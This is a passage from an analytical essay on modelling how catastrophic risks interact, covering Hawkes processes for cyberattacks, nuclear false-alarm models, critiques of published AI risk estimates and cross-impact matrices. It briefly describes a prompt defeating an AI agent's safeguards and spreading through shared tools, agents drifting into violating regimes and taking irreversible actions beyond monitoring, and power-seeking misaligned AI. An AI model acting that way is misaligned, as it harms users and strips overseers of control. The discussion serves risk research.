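Interaction without dependence raises the average hazard by less than half, and the strongest dependence without interaction raises it by about 80%. The two together multiply it by ten. Much of this increase comes from slower repair, and a crisis can easily occupy the people who would have fixed the first failure. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a communications failure can hinder emergency coordination, which can delay repairs and so prolong the communications failure.

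The four-state model still does not record which failure came first. If the order affects the danger, the analyst has to split the joint state in two, one for each order. The number of rates also grows quickly as failures are added. Two failures need eight rates for onset and recovery and four hazards of catastrophe, while five failures need 160 rates and 32 hazards.

### Events that trigger further events

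Multi-state models suit failures that last. For brief events that recur, such as cyberattacks, statisticians often use a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate of spontaneous events, the sum runs over all past events at times tᵢ, and φ is the extra rate that an event contributes, which usually fades over time. The total area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of events that each event directly triggers. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) gives the critical value as one. Above that value, events multiply without limit. When n is below one, each spontaneous event leads on average to 1/(1 − n) events in total, counting itself, so n = 0.5 gives two events and n = 0.9 gives ten.

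When there are several kinds of event, each kind can trigger the others. Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2021), in *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, fitted a model of this sort to data breaches in US industry, grouped by type and target. Two kinds of failure can each look manageable alone but be much less so together. Suppose that each failure triggers, on average, 0.5 further failures of its own kind. Either kind alone then produces clusters of two failures on average. If each failure also triggers 0.4 of the other kind, the combined branching ratio is 0.9 and the average cluster has ten failures. With 0.6 of the other kind, the ratio is 1.1 and the expected number of failures grows without limit, which would not happen with either kind alone.

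*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the same mathematics to a fleet of AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. One agent's failure can spread to others, for example when a prompt that defeats one agent's safeguards reaches the rest through a shared tool. In the paper's simplest case, every agent can affect every other equally, and splitting the fleet into equal, isolated groups divides the branching ratio by the number of groups. A fleet with a ratio of 1.5 would be unstable, but splitting it in two would lower the ratio to 0.75 in each half and make both stable. The paper's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from deployed agents.

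*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) estimates how much real cyberattacks raise the rate of further attacks, using 2,528 attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public database. In the paper's basic model, spontaneous attacks arrive at a rate of 2.7 a day. Each attack initially adds 0.92 a day to the rate of further attacks, and this increase halves about every 11 hours. The branching ratio is 0.61, which gives an overall rate of 2.7 / (1 − 0.61), or about 6.9 attacks a day, matching the data.

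Boumezoued and colleagues then added an outside influence to the model, the publication of software vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit against many targets. With the largest list of vulnerabilities, from the US National Vulnerability Database, the branching ratio fell to 0.36. The overall rate of attacks in the model hardly changed, but earlier attacks triggered a smaller share of them. A spontaneous attack leads to an average of about 0.6 further attacks in the extended model, compared with about 1.6 in the basic one.

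### Contagion and shared causes

A shared cause can produce the same clustering as contagion. Suppose an outside condition, such as a newly published software flaw, raises the rate of incidents from one a month to five in half of all months, and no incident ever triggers another. The monthly count then has a mean of 3 and a variance of 7. A common shortcut estimates the branching ratio from such counts as 1 − √(mean/variance), which here gives 0.35. An analyst who assumed a Hawkes process would wrongly conclude that each incident triggers about 0.35 others on average.

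Boumezoued and colleagues show how large the error can be by simulating attacks with a true branching ratio of 0.71 and frequent outside shocks. A model that included the shocks estimated the ratio at 0.69, while one that left them out estimated it at 1.04, wrongly implying that a stable process was runaway. Their estimate of 0.36 for real attacks could fall further if the attacks had other shared causes missing from lists of vulnerabilities. For the same reason, *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies* warns that the economic cycle can distort estimates of the branching ratio.

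*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) sets out both explanations. In a Cox process, an outside factor changes the rate of events, and the events do not affect each other. Cox and Hawkes processes can both reproduce the observed tendency of busy periods to follow busy periods. AI incidents also clustered in 2026, but their timing alone cannot show whether one led to another.

Isolating the first victim protects the rest if incidents trigger each other, but it does little if they share a software flaw, in which case a patch is much more effective. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that telling these explanations apart takes a better research design rather than more data of the same kind. An operator of AI agents could vary which agents can contact one another and see whether the clusters change.

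### A worked case: inadvertent nuclear war

The most developed published example of a catastrophe whose likelihood depends on a prior state is about nuclear weapons. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches missiles because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. It combines a fault tree with constant false-alarm rates, and calculates the rate of mistaken launches separately for calm periods and for crises between the two countries.

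Their false-alarm rates come from US records for 1977–1983, when there were 43 to 255 minor alarms and either zero or two serious ones a year. They assume that in calm periods both satellites and radar must indicate an attack before leaders face a decision. In a crisis, one type of sensor is enough, and a minor alarm that operators cannot explain in time may count as evidence of an attack.

In the model, the yearly probability of a crisis is between 0 and 0.06, with 0.02 the most likely value, and each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Using the averages of these ranges, the two countries are in crisis for about 14 hours a year, or less than 0.2% of the time. Yet crises account for roughly half of the estimated risk, which has a mean of 0.02 a year. The risk per hour is therefore several hundred times as high during a crisis as in calm periods.

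Leaders' greater willingness to launch explains little of this difference. In a supplement, Barrett and colleagues put the average probability that leaders respond to a convincing false alarm by launching at one-third in calm periods and one-half in crises. Much more of the difference comes from the number of alarms that could be taken seriously, because the state of the world changes how people interpret events that would have happened anyway.

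Barrett and colleagues' model has strong interaction but no dependence between crises and ordinary false alarms. It treats the start of a crisis as an outside event, and a false alarm cannot cause or prolong one. Barrett and colleagues also assume that terrorists do not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. If either link exists, crises coincide with false alarms or terrorist attacks more often than in the model.

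The yearly risk is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.07. The 37 years without such a war are only enough to reject average estimates above about 0.08. The crisis figures also imply a mistaken launch in very roughly one crisis out of three. That seems high, but the most likely value is based on a single crisis, the Cuban Missile Crisis, which is too little history to refute it. Barrett and colleagues think that several of their inputs are too high and that the model omits other ways for a war to start. They advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

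The structure is still useful for comparing policies. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm. This would make a false alarm during a crisis less dangerous, though it would not prevent crises or false alarms. The median yearly risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003, or from 0.003 to 0.0003 if mistaken launches are possible only during a crisis.

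*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) later extended the approach to 14 scenarios, which differ partly in whether a conventional war or another crisis comes before the nuclear attack.

### State-dependent hazards for AI

Several accounts of AI risk describe a hazard that rises as failures accumulate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a single decisive event with an accumulative path, on which smaller disruptions weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the terms used here, the disruptions move society into higher-hazard states faster than it can recover. Kasirzadeh does not give rates for these moves, nor do Sienicki and Sienicki for the feedback loops they describe.

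*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) comes closer to a usable method. It describes a Markov chain with operational, minor-failure, major-failure and repair states. An analyst can represent the introduction of AI by changing the probabilities of moving between these states or by adding a state, such as an AI-induced meltdown. The analyst can then simulate how long the process takes to reach an absorbing state.

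Nagaraj and Lee model a conditional catastrophe hazard for AI. An agent switches at random between a benign and a violating regime, for example because someone has compromised one of its tools, and the rate of catastrophe depends on the regime. Catastrophe here means an irreversible action, such as sending a payment or executing a trade, which is far smaller in scale than a global disaster. The model has only one kind of violation, so it has no state in which two routes to catastrophe are active together.

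Their results also limit the case for faster recovery. Because Nagaraj and Lee assume that nothing operators do while the agent is running affects when the irreversible action occurs, monitoring cannot lower its probability in their model. Operators can lower it only by preventing the action in advance, for example by removing the agent's authority to make payments. In the two-state example above, recovery helps because it ends the dangerous period early. In a real system, it helps only if operators can notice the dangerous period and end it before the irreversible action.

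Some of these rates can be measured on a small scale. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimates a Markov chain from records of AI agents at work, with a safety violation as the absorbing state. Agents in a "mild" risk state had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% for agents in a "critical" state. This reversal came largely from mixing different kinds of task. Within each kind, higher risk levels were more dangerous, but mild states were most common in research and communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation. A model of AI catastrophe could rank dangers in the wrong order for the same reason if its states are too broad.

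No published model from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate how the hazard of a global AI catastrophe changes when failures on two routes are present at once. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that current methods cannot handle the number of variables involved or the dynamic interactions between them. The mathematics for two failures is old and simple, and the four-state model has only twelve rates, few enough to ask experts for directly. The most important rate, the hazard in the joint state, is harder to estimate because that state may never have occurred.

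## Whether published AI risk estimates include interactions

To use the excess-risk identity, one must know how often failures on different routes coincide and how likely catastrophe is when they do. A list of separate routes contains neither number. The test of whether a published estimate supplies them is whether it covers more than one route, lets the probability of one route depend on what happens on another, and gives coinciding failures their own probability of ending in catastrophe, rather than one worked out from the separate routes.

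Several of the best-known estimates are single figures. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) multiplies six probabilities to estimate the risk from misaligned AI. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a probability for each of several threats to humanity and a combined figure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) debated and revised their forecasts.

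Other researchers have built explicit models or procedures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks for judging when cyber risk becomes intolerable. The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues guides assessors through the hazards of a single AI system. AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which name capability levels that require extra safeguards.

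| Estimate or method | More than one route? | Can one route's probability depend on another's? | Does the joint state have its own outcome probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | No, misalignment only | No | No |
| Ord | Yes, including threats other than AI | Discussed, but not modelled | No |
| Survey by Grace and colleagues | Yes, in its general question | Only in the respondent's head | Only in the respondent's head |
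| Tournament reported by Karger and colleagues | Yes | Only in the forecaster's head | Only in the forecaster's head |
| Cyber models by Murray and colleagues | No, misuse only | No | No |
| Threshold networks by Jackson and colleagues | Not in the case study, which covers phishing | The method allows it | The method allows it |
| Framework by Wisakanto and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by the assessor's judgement | Optional, and for pairs of system features rather than routes |
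| Developers' safety frameworks | Yes, but each hazard separately | No | No |

### Single figures

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six claims about the period up to 2070, where each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. The claims are that it will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan strategically (65%); that people will have strong incentives to build them (80%); that aligned versions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%); that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%); that this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (40%); and that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95%). The result is about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

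As on a path through an event tree, multiplying these probabilities does not require the steps to be independent. But all six steps lie on one route, so a war or a wave of cyberattacks can affect the result only by changing one of the six numbers. For example, the 40% for disempowerment could apply whatever else is happening, or it could be an average of 35% in calm conditions and 85% during an international crisis that has a one in ten chance of being under way. The total is 5% in both cases, even though the second includes a large interaction. The 5% is therefore an average across conditions, and adding an extra term for misalignment during a crisis would count some catastrophes twice.

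Ord estimates the chances of existential catastrophes over roughly a century. He gives 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused risks, and 1 in 50 for other foreseeable human-caused risks. He gives about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. These figures add up to 19%. If the catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be just under 18%. Ord's combined figure is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

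Ord's total is slightly lower than it would be if the catastrophes were independent, but the gap is too small to show that he assumed a positive correlation between them, since he warns that the individual estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Each entry is also the probability of a complete catastrophe, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the entries, and comparing the two cannot show whether the risks are worse in combination.

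Elsewhere in the book, Ord discusses combinations in terms of risk factors, which are conditions that raise existential risk without having to be existential catastrophes themselves. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that if such a war were certain not to happen, about a tenth of all existential risk over the century would disappear, which is more than one percentage point. This is an estimate of how much one condition adds to the danger from others, but it mixes several effects. War might push governments to deploy untested AI systems, making misalignment failures more frequent. It might also stop governments from cooperating to contain such a failure, making the failure more dangerous. Only the second effect is interaction in the sense of the identity. Ord does not separate the two effects or give the share that involves AI.

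It is even harder to tell whether survey answers include interactions. A researcher who answers "5%" may have imagined one misaligned system, a war in which several AI failures coincide, or nothing in particular. Grace and colleagues asked different groups of respondents differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% when the question was whether AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% when it was whether human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The narrower cause cannot be more probable than the broader one that contains it, and subtracting the second median from the first to isolate the other routes and their interactions would give a negative number.

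In the tournament, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among subject experts. This gap could reflect different views about individual routes to extinction, about how they combine, or both. Questions about one cause at a time also need a rule for classifying catastrophes with two causes. Without one, if an AI failure helped start a nuclear war, some forecasters would count the war under AI, others under nuclear weapons, and others under both.

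### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The cyber models are the most detailed numerical work in the table. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, the modelled expected damage is higher when attackers use the AI of October 2025 than when they use none. Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. The estimates for the other eight came from a language model playing five invented experts.

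Each attack is a chain of steps, such as breaking in, moving through the network and stealing data. The estimators give the probability of each step, assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the attackers' AI has reached a certain score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Conditioning on the previous step matters because attackers can differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the rest pass each step with probability 0.3. The average for any one step is 0.6, so treating three steps as independent gives a probability of 0.6³, or 0.216, of passing all three. The true probability is (0.9³ + 0.3³)/2 = 0.378, because most attackers who get past the early steps are skilled.

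The models can therefore allow for dependence within a single attack, but they cannot be used more widely. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network has too few parameters to give, for instance, the probability that one step succeeds given that another has succeeded. This does not matter to an analyst who only wants to know whether the whole attack succeeds, but it would matter to one who wanted to connect the attack to a failure on another route. For example, if a misaligned AI system had already leaked a company's passwords, the analyst would need to know how likely the later steps are when attackers get in that way, and the published factorisation does not include that probability.

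The method behind the models also deliberately leaves out some dependence. In their earlier methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they avoid steps whose outcomes would send the attack down different paths. Where attackers have several alternative paths to the same goal, the calculation uses noisy-OR logic, which treats the paths as succeeding or failing independently and so rules out synergy. The method can represent a known common cause, such as the attackers' skill, as a shared node. For links with no identifiable cause, the paper mentions copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into one, but does not use them.

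Another omitted link is between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 100 attackers each succeed with probability 0.1, and a 50% chance that 300 attackers each succeed with probability 0.3. The expected number of successful attacks is 50, the average of 10 and 90. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average probability of success (0.2) gives only 40, because it ignores that the two rise together.

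The simulations do preserve one kind of correlation, between estimates from the same expert. In each run, Murray and colleagues draw every factor from one expert, so if that expert expects AI to help attackers greatly at several steps, those estimates are used together. This correlation is not evidence that the events themselves depend on each other.

The cyber models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they use a modified model whose weights are public. Because the models set access at 100%, a theft from an AI developer doesn't affect their estimates. The authors suggest adding a factor for the probability of access. A security failure such as a theft could then raise that probability, making misuse more likely in the model.

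The other gap concerns criminals who break into companies and sell the stolen passwords. Much of the harm comes later, when someone else uses the passwords in a ransomware attack, in which criminals demand payment after locking a victim's files or threatening to publish them. Murray and colleagues estimate this later harm only roughly, and propose linking the break-in model to the ransomware model in future. This would better represent how one event leads to another, but both models would still cover only misuse.

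The Bayesian networks that Jackson and colleagues propose are more flexible. With full probability tables, a network could include a misaligned system, a hostile group and a separate outcome probability for the two together, though someone would still have to supply that probability. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether to build one network for each class of threshold or one large network for many. In the near term they expect small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions, and their case study covers only AI-assisted phishing. They caution that practical versions often reduce each node to success or failure, which can leave out partial successes and interaction effects.

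### Procedures for assessing AI systems

Developers' safety frameworks mostly state thresholds in words. In the comparison by Jackson and colleagues, OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Microsoft's includes giving meaningful help with destructive attacks to people of low or medium skill. These thresholds describe what a system can do rather than the probability of a catastrophe, and a company that checks each one separately has nowhere to record the combined effect of two capabilities. A system just below both a cyber threshold and an autonomy threshold would trigger neither, even if that combination were more dangerous than reaching either threshold alone. Wisakanto and colleagues make the broader criticism that such frameworks overlook interactions between capabilities and between AI systems.

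Their own framework comes closest to a yes on all three questions. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. In an optional stage, they pair these features in a matrix and ask whether each pair opens a new path to harm, amplifies a known one or changes its character. They treat every important interaction as a scenario with its own severity and likelihood, so they do not have to infer the danger of a pair from the danger of each feature alone.

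However, the pairs are not pairs of routes. One example in the paper combines advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to computer systems, which together allow an attack that no two of them would. All three features could belong to a single route, as with the risk factors in the Sienicki formula. An assessor could use the same matrix to consider a combination of routes, such as a misaligned system during a war, but the procedure does not require this.

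The results also cannot be put directly into the identity, because the supposedly separate estimates already include some of the interaction. The single-feature scenarios come from what the framework calls bottleneck analysis, in which the assessor imagines one feature at its highest plausible level while the others stay at their existing levels rather than dropping to zero. A scenario about cybersecurity knowledge therefore assumes whatever reasoning ability and access the system already has.

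The framework then reports the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding the levels up. Wisakanto and colleagues choose the maximum so that averaging does not dilute the worst scenarios, which is sensible for a warning system. However, an interaction then changes the overall score only if its risk level is higher than that of every other scenario. If two single-feature scenarios and their combination all fall in the same band, including the combination does not change the score. The report card lists interaction scenarios in a separate column, but it does not show how much they add to the total risk.

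### The case for and against modelling dependence

In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues conclude that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption that "is rarely justified". Their example is that an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. A model that treats the two abilities as unrelated will underestimate how often an attacker has both.

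The finding is based on expert discussion and the paper's own analysis, not on a count of models. The paper mainly covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. The finding is still credible, because some of the people who wrote the paper built the cyber models, the threshold networks and the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, so they are describing a weakness in their own field. The cyber models are a partial exception, since they condition each step of an attack on the one before. The finding is about parameters within a single model, which usually covers one scenario. The gap is wider between routes, because nobody has joined the models of different routes.

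Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods give something like a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. But they also say that leaving out interactions between factors can make an estimate too high or too low. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, already averages over crises, so it will be too high as a measure of the risk from misalignment on its own.

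The same paper gives an argument against modelling dependence. Representing the links between parameters may require new parameters that are so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Participants in the workshop were similarly sceptical of detailed models built on little data, which can give a false impression of accuracy.

In the running example, two failures each have a probability of 0.10, the separate routes add up to a risk of 0.010, and the interaction contrast is 0.30. Assuming independence fixes the probability of the joint state at 0.01 and the total risk at 0.013. If the analyst instead assumes nothing about the dependence, the joint state could have any probability from 0 to 0.10, and the total risk could be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.040. This uncertainty existed before the extra parameter was added, but the independence assumption hid it.

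The objection is stronger against a single guess than against a range. Suppose the failures are independent, but an expert puts the probability of the joint state at 0.05. The estimated total is then 0.025, almost twice the true figure, and the simpler model would have been closer. With no evidence about dependence, an analyst has good reason to keep the simple model as a baseline and report how much the total changes as the correlation varies over its plausible range. The correlation is not worth estimating if the total hardly changes, but if the total changes enough to alter a decision, leaving the correlation out could affect that decision.

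Jackson and colleagues favour keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing their outputs, because disagreement reveals which assumptions matter most. At least one model must include dependence between the routes for this comparison to show whether it matters. If every model treats the routes separately, they may agree closely and all miss the same joint state.

Some machine-written wiki pages give exact interaction coefficients for pairs of AI risks. To use one, an analyst would need to know whether it is on an additive or a multiplicative scale, what baseline it applies to, and which data or expert judgements produced it. Without that information, even a precise coefficient is not evidence of the size of an interaction.

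### Arguments that assert interaction without numbers

Philosophers have argued more directly that AI risks combine. In Bales's polycrisis model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to do more damage than they would separately, and the result could be catastrophic. Each of these three claims needs different support and leaves a different quantity in the identity unknown.

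The claim about harms is the easiest to accept, but it covers only how often single failures happen, not how often they overlap. The claim about interaction needs at least one believable mechanism, such as disinformation that makes it harder for a government to respond to a cyberattack. One mechanism is enough to show that some pairs of harms are superadditive, but not that harms from AI are superadditive on the whole, because other pairs may dampen each other. For instance, an economic slump caused by automation might reduce the money available for building more dangerous systems. Finding the net effect would require weighting each pair by how often it occurs.

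The claim about catastrophe does not follow from the other two, because combined harm can far exceed the sum of the separate harms and still fall far short of a global disaster. Bales's argument gives a reason to look for states in which risks occur together and to distrust estimates that simply add the separate harms. It is compatible with combined harm exceeding that sum by almost any amount.

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, smaller disruptions can weaken society until a modest shock causes collapse. The account rests on a "perfect storm" scenario in which AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights build up together. The scenario shows concretely how a catastrophe could begin without one decisive event, but it is not evidence that this is likely, because Kasirzadeh chose how the disruptions would affect each other.

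Kasirzadeh's central idea does not require the disruptions to amplify each other. Suppose each disruption removes 20% of a society's original capacity to cope, and society collapses if less than half is left. One disruption leaves 80%, two leave 60% and three leave 40%. The losses only add up, but the third disruption raises the probability of collapse from zero to one. Every pair of disruptions has an interaction contrast of zero, so a model with only pairwise terms would show no risk. If accumulative risk works this way, estimating pairs of failures would miss it, and most published models don't do even that.

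Whether disruptions accumulate depends on how fast societies repair the damage and what they learn from it. A serious AI-enabled cyberattack could leave hospitals and banks more vulnerable to the next one, or it could prompt them to fix the flaws that the next one would have exploited. Kasirzadeh's account depends on the assumption that the first effect is larger over many years. The quantitative models offer little help in checking this assumption. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method applies to diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

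## Expert judgement: cross-impact matrices

Most published estimates of AI risk leave out how a failure on one route would change the probability of a failure on another. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate this effect directly, one pair of events at a time. Their answers fill a cross-impact matrix, a table of how each event would change the probability of every other. Analysts can use the matrix to estimate the probability of a joint state, one of the two quantities in the excess-risk identity.

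Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the method in 1966. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces it to a card game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away to mark its centenary. Each card named a possible event and its probability, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much more or less likely it made other events. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed a computer to play a similar game many times and count how often each event occurred.

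### Eliciting the numbers

An analyst first lists the events, usually between 10 and 40. Experts give each event a starting probability. Then, for every ordered pair, they estimate the new probability of the second event if the first occurs. The table shows a small matrix for the next five years, with invented numbers.

| Event | Starting probability | If the theft occurs | If the attack occurs | If the crisis occurs |
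|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft: a hostile group steals a leading AI model | 0.20 | – | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Attack: an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down a national power grid | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.15 |
| Crisis: two leading AI powers come close to war | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – |

Starting probabilities can mean two things. In some studies, experts judge each event as if none of the others had happened, and the simulation then adds their effects. In the version that Gordon calls more elegant, experts take the other events into account, so the starting probability is an average over futures with and without them. The table uses this second meaning, which limits the answers experts can give next without contradicting their starting probabilities.

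Of 100 possible futures, 20 contain a theft and 10 contain an attack. Even if every attack happened in a future with a theft, only 10 of those 20 futures would contain an attack, so the probability of an attack given a theft cannot exceed 0.5. In general,

[P(A) + P(B) − 1] / P(A) ≤ P(B given A) ≤ P(B) / P(A),

with zero as the lower limit if the left side is negative.

The table's figure of 0.40 is within the limit, but it may imply a stronger link between theft and attack than the expert intended. Eight of the 20 futures with a theft contain an attack, which leaves two attacks for the 80 futures without a theft, a probability of 0.025. An attack is therefore 16 times as likely with a theft as without one. An expert who thinks that an attack has a 10% chance without a theft and a 40% chance with one should have given a starting probability of 0.16.

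Answers that pass this test can still contradict each other. One of Gordon's illustrative matrices has two events with starting probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40. The first has a probability of 0.60 if the second occurs, which puts the probability of both at 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The second has a probability of 0.50 if the first occurs, which puts the same probability at 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. Both answers could be right if each describes the effect of one event on what happens afterwards, but then they are not ordinary conditional probabilities and the limits above do not strictly apply.

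### Repairing incoherent answers

Gordon's remedy is to ask the experts to decide which of their answers was wrong. This works for a few events, but with many events it is hard to tell which answer to change. In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues aim to prevent inconsistent answers. Before each new question, their method calculates the range of answers compatible with everything the expert has said so far. Experts can also give ranges instead of single numbers.

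In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo accept inconsistent answers from experts and search for the probabilities that fit them most closely. In their example, about electricity on a fictional island, plausible-looking judgements produce joint probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1. The method also shows which answers are furthest from the fitted values, so experts can reconsider them. A good fit shows only that the answers are nearly consistent, and they may all be wrong.

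In both methods, experts estimate how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to occur. In the table, an attack is four times as likely as its starting probability when a theft is known to occur, and a theft is four times as likely when an attack is. This ratio is always the same in both directions, so experts need to answer only half as many questions. For the same reason, it doesn't show which event causes the other.

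### One pass through the algorithm

Once the matrix is complete, a program simulates possible futures, using odds rather than probabilities. A theft raises the probability of an attack from 0.10 to 0.40, which multiplies the odds by six, from 0.11 to 0.67. The program calculates a factor like this for every pair of events, and another for when the first event does not occur.

Suppose the program picks the theft first and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The number is 0.13, which is below 0.20, so the theft occurs. This raises the probability of an attack to 0.40 and the probability of a crisis to 0.30. The program picks the crisis next and draws 0.71, so there is no crisis. This multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.86, lowering its probability to about 0.37. The last draw is 0.22, so the attack occurs, and the pass ends with a theft and an attack but no crisis.

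The program repeats this thousands of times, choosing a new random order each time. With these numbers, the three events keep overall probabilities of about 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20, as they should if the experts had already taken the other events into account. In about 65% of passes, none of the events happens. The theft and the attack occur without a crisis in about 5%, and all three occur in about 3%. If the events were independent, all three would occur in 0.4%.

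Analysts also use the matrix to test policies, by changing an entry and rerunning the simulation. The random order causes an error in these tests. Suppose better security rules out theft. According to the experts' answers, the probability of an attack should fall to 0.025. But half the passes simulate the attack before the theft, when the probability of an attack is still close to 0.10, so the simulation gives about 0.06.

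The same dilution appears in Gordon's chemical industry example. The experts put the probability of declining returns on research at 0.20, rising to 0.40 if governments intervene more in innovation. When the analyst makes intervention certain, the simulation gives 0.29, about halfway between the two. The other results of that test are also about halfway. To measure a policy's effect, an analyst should therefore decide the changed event first in every pass.

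### Scores instead of probabilities

Cross-impact balance analysis uses expert scores instead of probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics of the method, which dates from 2001. The analyst lists descriptors, such as international relations or safety testing, and the possible states of each. Experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other descriptors, usually from −3 to +3. A scenario consists of one state for each descriptor. It is consistent if, for every descriptor, no other state has a higher total score from the scenario's states than the chosen one.

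An invented scenario combines hostile international relations, frequent AI incidents and thorough safety testing. Hostile relations score −2 for thorough testing and +2 for minimal testing, because rivals are in a hurry. Frequent incidents score +1 for thorough testing and −1 for minimal testing. The scenario is inconsistent because it assumes thorough testing, which totals −1, while minimal testing totals +1. A program checks every combination in this way, or starts from an inconsistent one and keeps switching descriptors to their highest-scoring states until nothing changes. In Weimer-Jehle's example, which concerns the opinions of five acquaintances, only 2 of 243 scenarios are consistent.

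Salo and colleagues consider keeping only consistent scenarios too restrictive for risk assessment, where an estimate should err on the high side. They cite a matrix for which 3 of 324 scenarios are consistent, and construct others for which none is. The estimate may then leave out the risk from all the discarded scenarios.

The objection is especially serious for joint states, which may be dangerous without being stable. In the model of inadvertent nuclear war, for instance, about half the risk came from rare, short crises. Searching for self-consistent scenarios is a reasonable way to find conditions that could last for years, but it could easily discard a three-week crisis.

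### What pairs leave out

The invented matrix fixes the probability of each pair. The theft and the attack occur together with probability 0.08, the theft and the crisis with 0.06, and the attack and the crisis with 0.03. These figures allow the probability that all three occur to range from 0.01 to 0.03. At the low end, the probability of a crisis after both a theft and an attack is 0.125, lower than its starting probability. At the high end, it is 0.375. The simulation's figure of about 3% comes from the rule that factors multiply, which no expert was asked about.

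Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, but notes that asking about them would greatly increase the number of questions. Roponen and Salo find that many joint distributions can fit the same pairwise answers equally well, and their program selects one that is fairly close to uniform. Salo and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest overall risk that the answers allow, which shows how much uncertainty the experts' answers leave.

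The matrix also doesn't show how bad a combination would be unless catastrophe is one of its events. Even then, interactions of very different sizes can produce the same entries. In the running example with independent failures, the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 after either failure alone and 0.40 after both. The matrix would give catastrophe a starting probability of 0.013, rising to 0.085 given either failure, whether or not the other occurs. The entries would be the same if the background risk were 0.005, neither failure alone raised it, and both together raised it to 0.805. The interaction contrast is 0.30 in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

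To separate these cases, the analyst has to list the joint state as its own event or survey experts about full combinations. Rare combinations are also hard to estimate by simulation, because a scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 passes. Roponen and Salo's method calculates scenario probabilities directly, which avoids the sampling error but not the uncertainty in the experts' answers.

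### The forecasting record

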